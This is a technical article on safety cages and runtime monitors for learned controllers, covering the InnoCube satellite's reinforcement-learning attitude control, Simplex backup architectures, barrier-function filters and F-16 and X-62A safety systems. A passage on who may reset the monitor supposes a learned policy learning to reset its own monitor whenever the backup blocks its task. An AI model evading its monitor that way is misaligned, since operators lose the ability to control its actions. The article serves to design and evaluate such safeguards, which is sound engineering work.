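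The policy is a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units. Once a second, it receives 39 numbers describing the current and previous states and the last command, and it returns a torque for each of three reaction wheels. Each calculation takes 38 milliseconds on the satellite's 40 MHz microcontroller. The team trained the network entirely in simulation and then uploaded it.

Djebko and colleagues based their cage on the ECSS handbook and followed its advice to analyze failure modes first. They found three main ways to lose control of the satellite. A malfunctioning controller could use the wheels to spin the satellite faster than 20 degrees a second, which would strain its flexible antennas, weaken communications and reduce solar power. Wheels that had accumulated momentum from outside disturbances could pass it to the satellite's body when switched off. Wrong commands to the magnetorquers,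 coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field, could also spin the satellite up if they persisted.

The resulting limits changed once in the early flights.

| Limit | First manoeuvre | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed on X, Y, Z | 1,000, 1,000, 500 rpm | 1,500, 1,500, 700 rpm |
| Wheel torque, as change of speed | 50 rpm/s | 100 rpm/s |
| Body rate on each axis | 20 degrees/s | 20 degrees/s |
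| Duration | one radio pass, at most about 12 minutes | 15 minutes |

The team expresses torque as the rate of change of wheel speed because the two are proportional. Given the wheels' moment of inertia, 100 rpm/s corresponds to about 0.6 millinewton metres, or 30% of the maximum torque.

The software clips torque and wheel speed to their limits, even if the policy commands more. It enforces the body rate limit with a shutdown rule, because no actuator can cap the rate directly. The safety cage and the FDIR logic run in a separate module, in parallel with the 1 Hz control loop. A monitor in this module compares telemetry from the attitude control system, including wheel speeds, with limits that operators can change from the ground.

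If a value exceeds its limit, the software disables the controller and enters an idle state, sending no actuator commands. After a set time, it also switches off the wheels to save power. Operators then have to reset and reconfigure the system before another experiment.

By default, ECSS recommends that a control application's cage run in step with the learned algorithm. InnoCube's clipping does this, but its monitor runs alongside the algorithm and reacts after a breach. That seems acceptable because InnoCube's idle state is safe. The satellite has solar panels on all four long sides and generates more power than it uses, even while tumbling. A rule that only switched off the controller would not have helped Integral, whose batteries drained as it tumbled.

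### The flights

In the first manoeuvre, on 30 October 2025, the satellite was already rotating slowly and had to turn by about 149 degrees, based on the starting orientation in the paper. The policy had been trained without any of the limits in the table. In the simulator, its wheels could change speed by 336 rpm/s, almost seven times the software's limit in orbit. Even with its commands clipped, the policy brought the satellite within 1 degree of the target on all three axes after 114 seconds and kept it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording.

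The shutdown rule worried Djebko and colleagues more. They expected that the policy might exceed 20 degrees a second while turning to a distant target, since nothing in its training discouraged this, and that the cage would then switch it off mid-turn. They therefore trained it further in a simulator that contained the hard limits, and added a soft limit by penalizing body rates above 10 degrees a second. The satellite's operators had recommended that figure to leave a buffer below the shutdown threshold. A second penalty discouraged abrupt changes of command.

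The retrained policy flew two sequences in December, with thirteen manoeuvres in total. The satellite settled within 1 degree in all of them, taking 75 seconds on average, compared with 42 seconds in simulations of the same manoeuvres. Much of the difference probably comes from two wheel defects that the simulator did not include: the wheels could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after the software switched them on, and they sometimes failed to respond near zero speed.

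InnoCube's conventional controller flew the same two lists and reached the 1-degree band in five of thirteen cases. Little can be concluded from this about learned controllers in general, because the conventional controller's strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees, its designers had not tried to make it precise, and Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference rather than a competing design.

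The accuracy figures are also only relative to an assigned starting orientation, because InnoCube has no star tracker. The software added up the gyroscope's readings from that starting point. If the gyroscope reads 0.01 degrees a second too high or too low, an error of about 1.1 degrees accumulates in 114 seconds, and the telemetry doesn't show it because the controller and the evaluation use the same readings. Djebko and colleagues call their figures conservative because they include sensor noise and leftover bias. That is reasonable for noise, but a constant bias could make the true pointing worse than the figures suggest, which would matter more for a mission that had to point at a target.

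The cage also depends on the gyroscope, which supplies the body rates in the telemetry. If the gyroscope got stuck at zero, the satellite could spin faster than 20 degrees a second without triggering the rule. The clipping of wheel speeds would then be the only protection left.

### How much protection the wheel limits give

Djebko and colleagues point out that limits on torque and wheel speed also bound the rate at which the satellite can turn. Their published inertias are enough to work out the bound. If the body and the wheels start at rest and no outside torque acts, a wheel with inertia I and speed Ω turns the body at

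ω = I·Ω / J

in the opposite direction, where J is the body's moment of inertia about that axis. The wheel inertia is 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ kg·m². On the X axis, 1,500 rpm is 157 radians a second, which gives 0.208 radians a second, or 11.9 degrees.

| Axis | Body inertia (kg·m²) | Highest rate under the first limits | Highest rate under the later limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0428 | 8.0 degrees/s | 11.9 degrees/s |
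| Y | 0.0422 | 8.1 degrees/s | 12.1 degrees/s |
| Z | 0.00985 | 17.3 degrees/s | 24.2 degrees/s |

The satellite spins much more easily about the Z axis, which runs along its length, than about X or Y. For the first manoeuvre, the wheel limits alone would have kept a satellite starting from rest below 20 degrees a second on every axis. After the team raised the limits, this was still true for X and Y but not for Z, where the wheel would have to stay below about 578 rpm to keep the satellite under 20 degrees a second. From then on, only the rate monitor enforced that limit on Z.

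Assuming a start from rest also understates how fast the satellite could spin. On 13 December it was already turning at 6.2 degrees a second about Z when the manoeuvre began. If the monitor had not intervened, a faulty policy that drove the wheel the wrong way could have added 24 degrees a second, bringing the rate to about 30.

The torque limit determines how far the Z rate can overshoot the monitor's threshold between checks. At 100 rpm/s, the wheel can change the rate by about 3.5 degrees per second every second. If the monitor checks once a second against a threshold of 20 degrees per second, it could read 19.9 at one check and 23.4 at the next. At the full 336 rpm/s used in the original training, the second reading could be 31.5. Clipping the torque reduces the overshoot but doesn't remove it, so engineers who need the rate to stay below 20 at all times would have to set the threshold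 near 16.5.

Switching off the wheels in the idle state can leave the satellite spinning if an outside disturbance has added momentum. Without such a disturbance, switching them off is harmless for a satellite that started from rest, because the wheels cancel the body's rotation as they coast to a stop. Suppose a disturbance has pushed steadily on the satellite and the Z wheel has absorbed the momentum, so that the body is still while the wheel runs at 700 rpm. Every reading is within its limit. If the software now switches the wheel off, the momentum returns to the body, which ends up turning at 24 degrees a second.

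InnoCube is exposed to this because it is noticeably magnetic, so the Earth's field exerts a torque on it. The magnetorquers in use cancel most of the effect but leave a magnetic moment of roughly 0.11 A·m². In a field of 40 microteslas, typical at that altitude, the torque is at most 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ N·m. Over 15 minutes this adds up to 0.0039 N·m·s of angular momentum, close to the 0.0042 N·m·s that the Z wheel holds at 700 rpm. The real build-up should be smaller because the field's direction changes along the orbit. The team gives safety and power as the reasons for the 15-minute timeout, but it probably also helps keep the wheel from reaching its momentum limit. An hour-long experiment under the same speed limits could reach it.

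### A cage that never tripped

Djebko and colleagues report that no experiment triggered the safety cage. They presumably mean the shutdown, since clipping alters commands without interrupting anything. The result is encouraging about the policy, but the paper describes only 16 manoeuvres by the learned controller. If these were independent trials, the absence of trips is still just compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one trip in every six manoeuvres.

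The flights never triggered the shutdown, so they provide less evidence about whether the safety limits work. A deliberate test would be fairly easy because operators can change the limits by telecommand. They could set the body-rate threshold to 5 degrees a second, order a fast turn and check whether the satellite goes idle as designed.

In flight, the measured wheel speed sometimes jumps when the actual speed does not, which could cause false alarms. On 15 December, the Z reading jumped by about 185 rpm. Readings are least reliable below 350 rpm, and a 185 rpm jump at 350 rpm would give a reading of 535 rpm. That is below the later limit of 700 rpm but above the limit of 500 rpm in force for the first manoeuvre. Requiring two consecutive readings beyond the limit would remove most of these false alarms but add another second of delay.

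Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) reports that a network trained by reinforcement learning pointed a US Air Force Research Laboratory satellite within a single orbit. The laboratory added a watchdog designed to hand control to backup systems in unfamiliar situations, and a set of limits on the satellite's state and the network's commands. The laboratory ran both in *shadow mode*, where they recorded what they would have done but could not take control. Infobae presents the flight as the first in which AI took direct control of an essential spacecraft function, but its article appeared nine months after InnoCube's first manoeuvre.

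Shadow mode is a good way to measure how often a set of rules would interrupt a policy without the risk that a badly chosen rule ends the experiment, but the rules provide no protection in this mode. InnoCube's cage was active from the first manoeuvre, so it is the better example of a hard constraint, even though it never had to intervene.

The evidence is too limited to support the University of Würzburg's conclusion, in its announcement of the first flight, that AI can be reliably applied in safety-critical missions. The team selected a satellite on which a loss of control does little harm, and limited each experiment to 15 minutes. Further tests were due by June 2026, when the funding was to end. In January the satellite was still fully functional, according to the University of Würzburg's *One year in space* (2026), and the university intended to keep operating it with students after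 the funding ended.

### What fixed rules cannot do

ECSS acknowledges that a cage can be so tight that the learned component can't do its job, or so loose that it lets harmful outputs through. Designers who set fixed limits on separate quantities often can't avoid both problems at once.

The braking vehicle shows why, since its stopping distance depends on its speed. Suppose the designers may use only two fixed rules, a maximum speed and a minimum distance. If the maximum speed is 10 m/s, the minimum distance has to be 50 m. The vehicle is then safe but can't get closer than 50 m to anything, although at 2 m/s it would need only 2 m to stop. If the designers reduce the minimum distance to 20 m so that the vehicle can do useful work, both rules allow it to travel at 10 m/s when it is 25 m from an obstacle, and a collision is then inevitable.

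InnoCube's wheel limits have the same defect. If a satellite may start out rotating at 5 degrees a second about Z, its wheel would have to stay below about 430 rpm to guarantee that the body never exceeds 20 degrees a second. The same cap would unnecessarily limit a satellite starting from rest to 15 degrees a second. Neither the wheel-speed rule nor the body-rate rule accounts for the total momentum of body and wheels, which is the quantity that matters. Every reading can therefore be normal just before the software switches off a loaded wheel.

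A satellite can lose control of its rotation before it breaks any rule. Once the Z wheel reaches 700 rpm, clipping stops it from absorbing more momentum in that direction. If the magnetic torque continues, the body begins to turn and the policy's commands cannot stop it. Wheel speed, torque and body rate all stay within their limits until the body is rotating at 20 degrees a second.

Designers can reduce these problems by making limits depend on circumstances. For satellite docking, ECSS suggests applying the cage only when the spacecraft is close to its target. The vehicle could likewise have a speed limit for each band of distance, for instance 5 m/s below 50 m and 3 m/s below 12.5 m. More bands bring the rules closer to the true boundary. This works for two quantities, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added quantity. InnoCube has three body rates and three wheel speeds.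 With ten bands for each, a complete table would have a million entries, too many to review by hand, and it still wouldn't include the satellite's orientation.

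## Backup controllers and the return of control

A simple, trusted backup controller can make a complete table of limits unnecessary. If the backup could still bring the machine to safety after the policy's next command, that command is acceptable and the policy can keep control.

Engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. It has an unverified *advanced controller*, here the learned policy, a backup simple enough to verify, and switching logic that chooses between the two at every step. According to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), its original purpose was to safely upgrade control systems already in operation.

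### The decision rule

Let β(x) be the backup's command in state x. Let B be the backup's own recoverable set, the states from which the backup keeps every limit respected once it is in control. If the policy's command is a, the system carries out

u = a if f(x, a) is in B, and u = β(x) otherwise

A machine that starts in B stays in B, because accepted commands and the backup's commands both lead to states in B. This holds for any policy.

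B can't be larger than the recoverable set R, and is often smaller, because the backup's commands are only some of those the actuators can deliver. If the backup brakes at 0.5 m/s² when the brakes could deliver 1 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 100 m instead of 50 m, so the monitor has to override the policy much earlier.

In the *explicit* form of the rule, engineers compute B in advance and the monitor checks whether the next state is in B. For the braking vehicle, B contains the states with d ≥ v²/(2a), where a is now the braking rate of 1 m/s². Suppose the vehicle is 60 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the policy commands it to accelerate at 1 m/s² for one second. The vehicle would cover 10.5 m and reach 11 m/s, leaving 49.5 m when it needs 60.5 m to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the backup controller applies the brakes. A second later the vehicle is 50.5 m away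 at 9 m/s and needs only 40.5 m to stop.

Holding the speed at 10 m/s would have left exactly the 50 m needed, so full braking was unnecessary. Plain Simplex has no intermediate option, unlike filters that correct a command as little as possible.

In the *implicit* form, nobody computes B. The monitor simulates the policy's command for one step and the backup from then on:

x₁ = f(x, a),  xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, β(xₖ))

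The monitor accepts the command if x₁ to xₙ are all admissible and xₙ lies in a small set of states that engineers know to be safe indefinitely, such as those in which the vehicle is stopped short of the obstacle. In the example, the simulated vehicle starts braking at 11 m/s with 49.5 m left and hits the obstacle 6.3 seconds later at 4.7 m/s, so the monitor rejects the command.

The condition on the last state is essential. If the monitor simulated only five seconds of braking, the run would contain no violation, because the vehicle would still be 7 m short of the obstacle. But the vehicle would be moving at 6 m/s and would need 18 m to stop.

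The explicit form requires more work beforehand, while the implicit form requires more computation as the machine runs. For a simulated racing car, Maderbacher and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to compute an initial set, and each check then took about 10 milliseconds. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes the implicit form, in which software predicts the aircraft's path under the backup controller and requires that path to end in a safe set.

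A monitor can also intervene too early and lose the benefit of the learned policy. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives the switching conditions from a function similar to the stopping margin. In simulations of local power grids with learned controllers, the switch came on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

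### Later designs

Later versions of Simplex relax different parts of the original. They also differ in what has to be correct for the guarantee to hold.

| Design | Backup | What must be correct | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | verified in advance | model, backup, switching logic | no violation |
| Neural Simplex | verified in advance | model, backup, switching logic | no violation |
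| Black-Box Simplex | unverified | model, runtime check, first stored plan | no violation |
| Bounded-liveness Simplex | verified in advance, extended later | model, backup, reachability analysis | no violation and no missed deadline |
| RECREG | learned | transition probabilities or their estimates | violation probability of at most ε |

In the original Simplex design, the policy learns nothing from a rejection. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) retrains the policy while the backup is in control. At each step, the software simulates what the policy's command would have done and adds the result to the training data. A command that the monitor would reject receives a large penalty, −20,000 in the experiment with a small rover. The policy can therefore learn from dangerous commands without the machine carrying them out.

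The simulated rover had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy from 1,000 starting points and ended a run if the policy issued a command that the monitor would have rejected. This happened in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards, and the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The system still needs the monitor because the retrained policy sometimes issues commands that would be rejected. Each update also changes the policy, so earlier measurements of how often it trips the monitor go out of date.

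**Black-Box Simplex.** Proving a backup correct is hard when it is itself a neural network or an optimisation program. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with a check of each plan before use. The monitor always stores one plan that it has already found to be safe, and every step proceeds as follows:

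1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one.
4. The machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If the backup crashes, takes too long or proposes a plan that would cause a collision, the machine continues with the plan already stored. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the first stored plan is safe and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. They also prove that the policy keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

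The design was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup consisted of networks derived from a drone collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. The monitor enforced a separation of 1,500 feet (457 m).

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
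| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made the aircraft take much larger detours. The half-foot margin with fifteen aircraft is acceptable only because the simulation had no wind or sensor error. In a separate test with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues included such errors and computed every position the robots might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds. The range of possible positions grew with time because a stored list of commands doesn't correct for drift.

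Computing time may also be a problem for large groups. The F-16 simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. One processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe when a check ran out of time, but it would take over from the policy more often.

**Bounded-liveness Simplex.** Some limits allow a condition only briefly, such as Solar Orbiter's 50-second limit on pointing away from the Sun. Logicians call this *bounded liveness*, a requirement that whenever one condition occurs, another must follow within a fixed time. Maderbacher and colleagues extend Simplex to such requirements by adding a clock to the state, so the recoverable set depends on how much time is left.

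In one simulation, a water tank that fell to 0.12 m had to be refilled to 0.3 m within 30 time units. The advanced controller never opened the inlet, and the backup took over at the last moment it could still meet the deadline. Switching this late gives the advanced controller as much time as possible, but the tank would miss the deadline if a real pump were slightly weaker than the modeled one. Designers should therefore subtract a margin from the time allowed.

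The method can also enlarge B during operation. If a command leads to a state outside B, the software tries to prove that the backup is safe from there too, which takes less than a second. If the proof fails, the software can search for a correction to the backup. This search took 4 hours for ten simulated laps of one racetrack and 18 hours for another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it before deployment. Their simulated car can change speed instantly, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method works when braking takes distance.

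*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also trains the backup. One policy learns to earn reward, and the backup learns to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The monitor accepts a command at step t only if the probability of a later violation, with the backup in control from the next step, is below a threshold εₜ. The thresholds add up to at most ε. If ε is 0.01 and an episode has 100 steps, an equal division allows 0.0001 per step.

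The result is a chance constraint, not a hard one. If the machine's transition probabilities are known, the guarantee applies from the first training step. If RECREG has to estimate them, the guarantee applies only after every command has been tried often enough in every state. For 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and a tolerance of 0.001, the published formula gives about ten billion trials of each command in each state, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. No physical machine could run that many trials, least of all with dangerous commands. The model-free version has a guarantee only once its estimates have converged, and the version for camera images depends on the accuracy of a learned model.

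A learned recovery policy could still be useful on a spacecraft as an intermediate level of FDIR, with a verified backup beneath it to enforce the hard limits.

### Where a recovery can end

A parked vehicle can usually stay where it is, but many machines have no state that remains safe indefinitely. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup controller switches off the pump, because the device can't remove insulin already delivered. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the monitor checks only that it won't fall too low. Switching off the pump is safe only for a while, because a patient left without insulin would eventually exceed the upper limit.

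Most tumbling satellites have to slow their rotation and face the Sun before the battery runs out, although InnoCube can idle while tumbling. Nagano and Schaub, in *Enhancing Fault Resilience in RL-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, simulate an Earth-observing satellite with a 160 watt-hour battery and a base power draw of 20 watts. Without sunlight, a full battery would last eight hours and one at 40% just over three. If recovery took up to an hour and the wheels drew another 10 watts, the backup would have to take over with at least 30 watt-hours left. The monitor therefore has to include battery charge in the state it checks.

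A backup controller that uses reaction wheels can stop the satellite's rotation only if the wheels can absorb the body's angular momentum in addition to the momentum they already hold.

An aircraft has to keep moving, so its safe state is a manoeuvre. Mehmood and colleagues start their simulations with a stored plan in which every F-16 flies in circles, and they also suggest circling to give people time to intervene. At the simulated speed of 246 m/s and a turn of 3 degrees a second, each circle has a radius of 4.7 km and takes two minutes. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary needs at least 4.7 km to turn away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. Since fuel is limited, the plan must also include a way to land.

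### The path to the safe state

A recovery can end in a safe state but violate a limit on the way there. Suppose a space telescope must turn its solar panels to the Sun. The shortest rotation might point the open telescope at the Sun partway through and destroy its detector, so the backup controller has to take a longer route. A monitor that checked only the final orientation would not detect the violation.

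Checks can also be too far apart in time. Two of the simulated F-16s flying head-on approach each other by 984 m every two seconds. They could be 470 m apart at one check, pass through each other, and be 514 m apart at the next. Both distances satisfy the 457 m minimum separation. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this by requiring that separation at all times, not just at the decision points every two seconds.

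The guarantee applies only if the machine starts in B, and a fault can push it outside. If a stuck thruster spins a satellite past its rate limit, the satellite will stay above the limit for some time while it slows down. The backup should have a defined response for this situation even though no proof covers it. If several limits conflict, designers have to decide in advance which to restore first. For example, a spacecraft with an almost empty battery may have to keep rotating fast for longer to charge.

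### The price of safe mode

Nagano and Schaub note that a sensor reading outside its expected range typically halts a satellite's tasks until someone resolves the fault, which can cause significant data loss. Their simulated satellite orbits the Earth every 95 minutes, so it loses about 15 orbits of images if it spends a day in safe mode.

A single reaction wheel fault interrupted Integral's observations for nine days, and another interrupted Swift's for thirty. If a learned policy caused two nine-day interruptions a year, the mission would lose about 5% of its time. A false alarm interrupts observations for as long as a real one if the ground team has to investigate both.

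Automatic recovery can also take a long time. In Phan and colleagues' rover experiment, the backup stopped the rover, turned it in a random safe direction and drove until there was enough room to hand control back. In the runs where it intervened, the backup was in control for an average of 156 steps, longer than the average run under the policy alone, which lasted 139 steps.

### Handing control back

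Returning control as soon as the monitor would accept the policy's next command can make the policy and the backup alternate rapidly. In Maderbacher and colleagues' water-tank example, one advanced controller kept the inlet open, and the backup closed it whenever a tank was nearly full. Each time the level had dropped enough, the advanced controller regained control and opened the inlet again. This switching broke no limits, but it would soon wear out a real valve. A reaction wheel that reversed direction once a second would use up the 10,000 reversals in the earlier wear example in under three hours.

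One remedy is to require a larger safety margin for returning control to the policy than for taking it away. Phan and colleagues' rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the backup takes over if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away after the next step. Of this, 0.20 m is braking distance, 0.20 m is the required clearance and 0.01 m covers gaps between the sensors. The policy needs 0.81 m to regain control. The extra 0.40 m is how far the rover travels in five control steps at top speed, so no action by the policy can trigger another takeover immediately.

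Another remedy is to simulate the policy before returning control to it. For the artificial pancreas, control returns only if the monitor would accept all of the policy's commands over a horizon of ten time steps. This avoids returning control to a policy that would drive the machine straight back to the boundary, but it requires a good model of the machine. Phan and colleagues found that the behaviour wasn't very sensitive to the exact margin or horizon.

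Neither choice affects the hard limit, because the monitor keeps checking every command after the return. A poor choice costs wear and working time.

These conditions concern the state of the machine, but FDIR must also address why the policy lost control. Suppose a flipped bit in the network's weights caused a harmful command. Once the backup has moved the vehicle away from the obstacle, the distance condition is met and the policy regains control with the same faulty weights. The software should therefore compare the weights with a stored checksum and reload them if they differ. If an actuator has failed, the limits and the simulation must match the damaged machine before the policy regains control. The policy can also run in shadow mode for a few minutes while the monitor counts how many of its commands it would reject.

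Designers may also want to limit how many times control returns to the policy automatically, because a policy that loses control three times in an hour probably has a problem that returning control again won't solve.

### Who may reset

In early Simplex systems, a controller that issued an unrecoverable command stayed off until someone re-enabled it, according to Phan and colleagues. InnoCube's shutdown rule works the same way. A manual reset gives people time to look for the cause. It is practical for a satellite that regularly passes over a ground station, but a probe out of contact for weeks could lose much of its mission waiting for a reset.

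A reasonable compromise is to return control to the policy automatically when the logic has identified a temporary cause, such as a gust of wind or a blocked sensor, and to require a person to return it when the cause is unknown or keeps recurring. The policy should not be able to reset the monitor. If it could, and training rewarded it for completing its task, it could learn to do so whenever the backup interfered with that task.

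### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) resembles the implicit form of Simplex, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. It predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares this path with a terrain map. In the recovery, the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up. If the pilot has almost no room left to avoid the ground, the system flies the recovery and then returns control.

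Development testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which operates the US Air Force's fighters. If the recoveries were independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, at 95% confidence. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the software.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying controllable aircraft into the ground and says the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of the deaths, but the 98% describes the system's claimed capability, which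 the saves alone can't confirm.

*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes what was considered the fourth confirmed save. SOFREP, a military news site, gives a timeline of a save in which the pilot didn't respond to his instructor's calls. The recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots (about 1,200 km/h). The aircraft had just lost about 2,000 feet in two seconds. At that rate, it would have hit the ground in less than nine seconds, even if the ground was at sea level.

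These saves are strong evidence that an automatic backup can take over a fast aircraft and return it safely, but not of how often a learned policy would need rescuing. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can also override Auto GCAS. That makes sense because a pilot may have information the system lacks, but if a learned policy could override the backup, the backup would no longer be a hard constraint.

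### Learned policies on the X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, has flown learned policies since late 2022. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the aircraft is protected by "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Calspan, a company involved in the aircraft's flight testing, says the upgrade for AI experiments did not change its safety systems.

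Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better", so the limits must leave room for that delay.

In 2023, learned policies on the X-62A flew mock dogfights against human pilots in ordinary F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. An independent safety system is especially valuable when the software changes this often, because nobody has to prove each new version safe before it flies.

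Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The team added such rules before the live flights, so the safety trips weren't the only protection against a manoeuvre that could break the aircraft.

According to the magazine, the pilots on board never had to take control from the AI during the flights leading up to the dogfights, and FlightGlobal reports the same of the dogfights. These reports are encouraging, but they don't show how often safety trips occurred, because a trip disconnects the policy without waiting for the pilot. The X-62A always carries a safety pilot who can diagnose a problem and land. An uncrewed aircraft would need a backup that could do both.

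In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, Army Recognition reported. The Air Force Test Center describes another test campaign that combined an outside developer's autonomous agent with enhanced safety rules to enforce user-set limits.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a more direct test of the limits on the same aircraft, in which human pilots deliberately tried to break them. The system succeeded at all 14 test points in September 2024. The software blended the pilot's commands smoothly with the backup's instead of switching abruptly to the backup. The sample is small, and a learned policy might find combinations of commands that no pilot tried, so the results can't be converted directly into a failure rate for such a policy. But these flights, unlike InnoCube's, did exercise the protection.

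## Filters and shields that correct commands

A Simplex monitor can only accept the policy's command or give control to the backup. A safety filter can also adjust the command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine recoverable. Engineers often build the filter from a barrier function when commands are continuous, such as torque or acceleration. When the policy chooses among a few options, such as opening or closing a valve, they can compute a shield from a formal rule and a model of the machine.

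### The barrier condition

A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to every state. Ideally, h is zero or positive inside the recoverable set and negative outside it. The braking vehicle's stopping margin, h = d − v²/(2a), is one example. The region where h ≥ 0 may be smaller than the recoverable set, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that it can't be larger if the barrier is valid.

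The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

α is a positive constant with units of 1/s. The margin h may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. Even if the policy always shrinks the margin as fast as allowed, h decays as h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never crosses it.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this kind of condition in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* to avoid the drawbacks of two simpler ones. Forbidding any decrease in h would force the vehicle to brake fully even a kilometre from the obstacle. Forbidding a decrease only where h = 0 leaves the policy's commands unchanged until the last moment, when the command jumps and may switch rapidly back and forth (*chattering*).

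To apply the condition to the vehicle, let u be its acceleration. The distance d shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)·u

Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives, for a moving vehicle,

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_policy)², subject to u ≤ a(αh/v − 1) and −a ≤ u ≤ a

For a single command, the solution is usually the smaller of the policy's request and the bound. For several actuators, it is the permitted set of commands closest to the request, which a *quadratic program* can find quickly. Ames and colleagues cite walking robots and model cars that ran controllers of this type 200 to 1,000 times a second.

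In the Simplex example, the vehicle is 60 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, a is 1 m/s², and the policy requests +1 m/s². The margin is 60 − 50 = 10 m. With α = 0.5 per second, the bound is 1 × (0.5 × 10/10 − 1) = −0.5 m/s², so the filter brakes at 0.5 m/s², whereas the Simplex monitor braked at the full 1 m/s².

The bound falls to −a when the margin reaches zero, so it never requires more than full braking while h ≥ 0. This is because h is the stopping margin. If h were the distance alone, h = d, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't include the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, covers an extension for limits of this kind, which control theorists say have a higher *relative degree*.

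### Correcting early or braking late

Suppose the policy holds the vehicle at 10 m/s and never brakes. With α = 0.5, the filter starts to intervene at 70 m, where the bound reaches zero. A monitor that switches to full braking as late as possible does so at 50 m.

| Seconds after the 70 m mark | Filter: braking (m/s²) | Filter: distance left | Late switch: braking (m/s²) | Late switch: distance left |
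|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 m | 0 | 70 m |
| 2 | 0.60 | 50.5 m | 1 | 50 m |
| 4 | 0.83 | 33.3 m | 1 | 32 m |
| 8 | 0.96 | 9.1 m | 1 | 8 m |

The gradual correction takes almost no extra time. After 12 seconds the late-braking vehicle has just stopped at the obstacle, and the filtered one is about 10 cm away and nearly at rest.

The main benefit is that the brakes have time to respond. If braking can grow by only 0.5 m/s² each second, as in the earlier rate-limit example, a late switch at 50 m causes a collision. In this approach, the braking commanded by the filter never grows faster than that, so the same brakes can follow it. This isn't guaranteed for every policy, because a sudden request to accelerate close to the obstacle would still make the filter's command jump.

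Correcting early also makes the filter interfere more. At 10 m/s, it reduces a requested acceleration of +1 m/s² within 90 m of the obstacle. With α = 0.1, it would force the vehicle to slow down within 150 m.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a computer that makes decisions at fixed intervals. While h is non-negative, the condition becomes

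h(next) ≥ (1 − s)·h(now), with 0 < s ≤ 1

At s = 1, the filter only checks that the next state is recoverable. As s approaches zero, it allows almost no decrease in the margin. If the vehicle at 60 m makes one decision per second, the filter changes the requested +1 m/s² to 0 m/s² at s = 1, −0.49 m/s² at s = 0.5, and almost −1 m/s² when s is close to zero.

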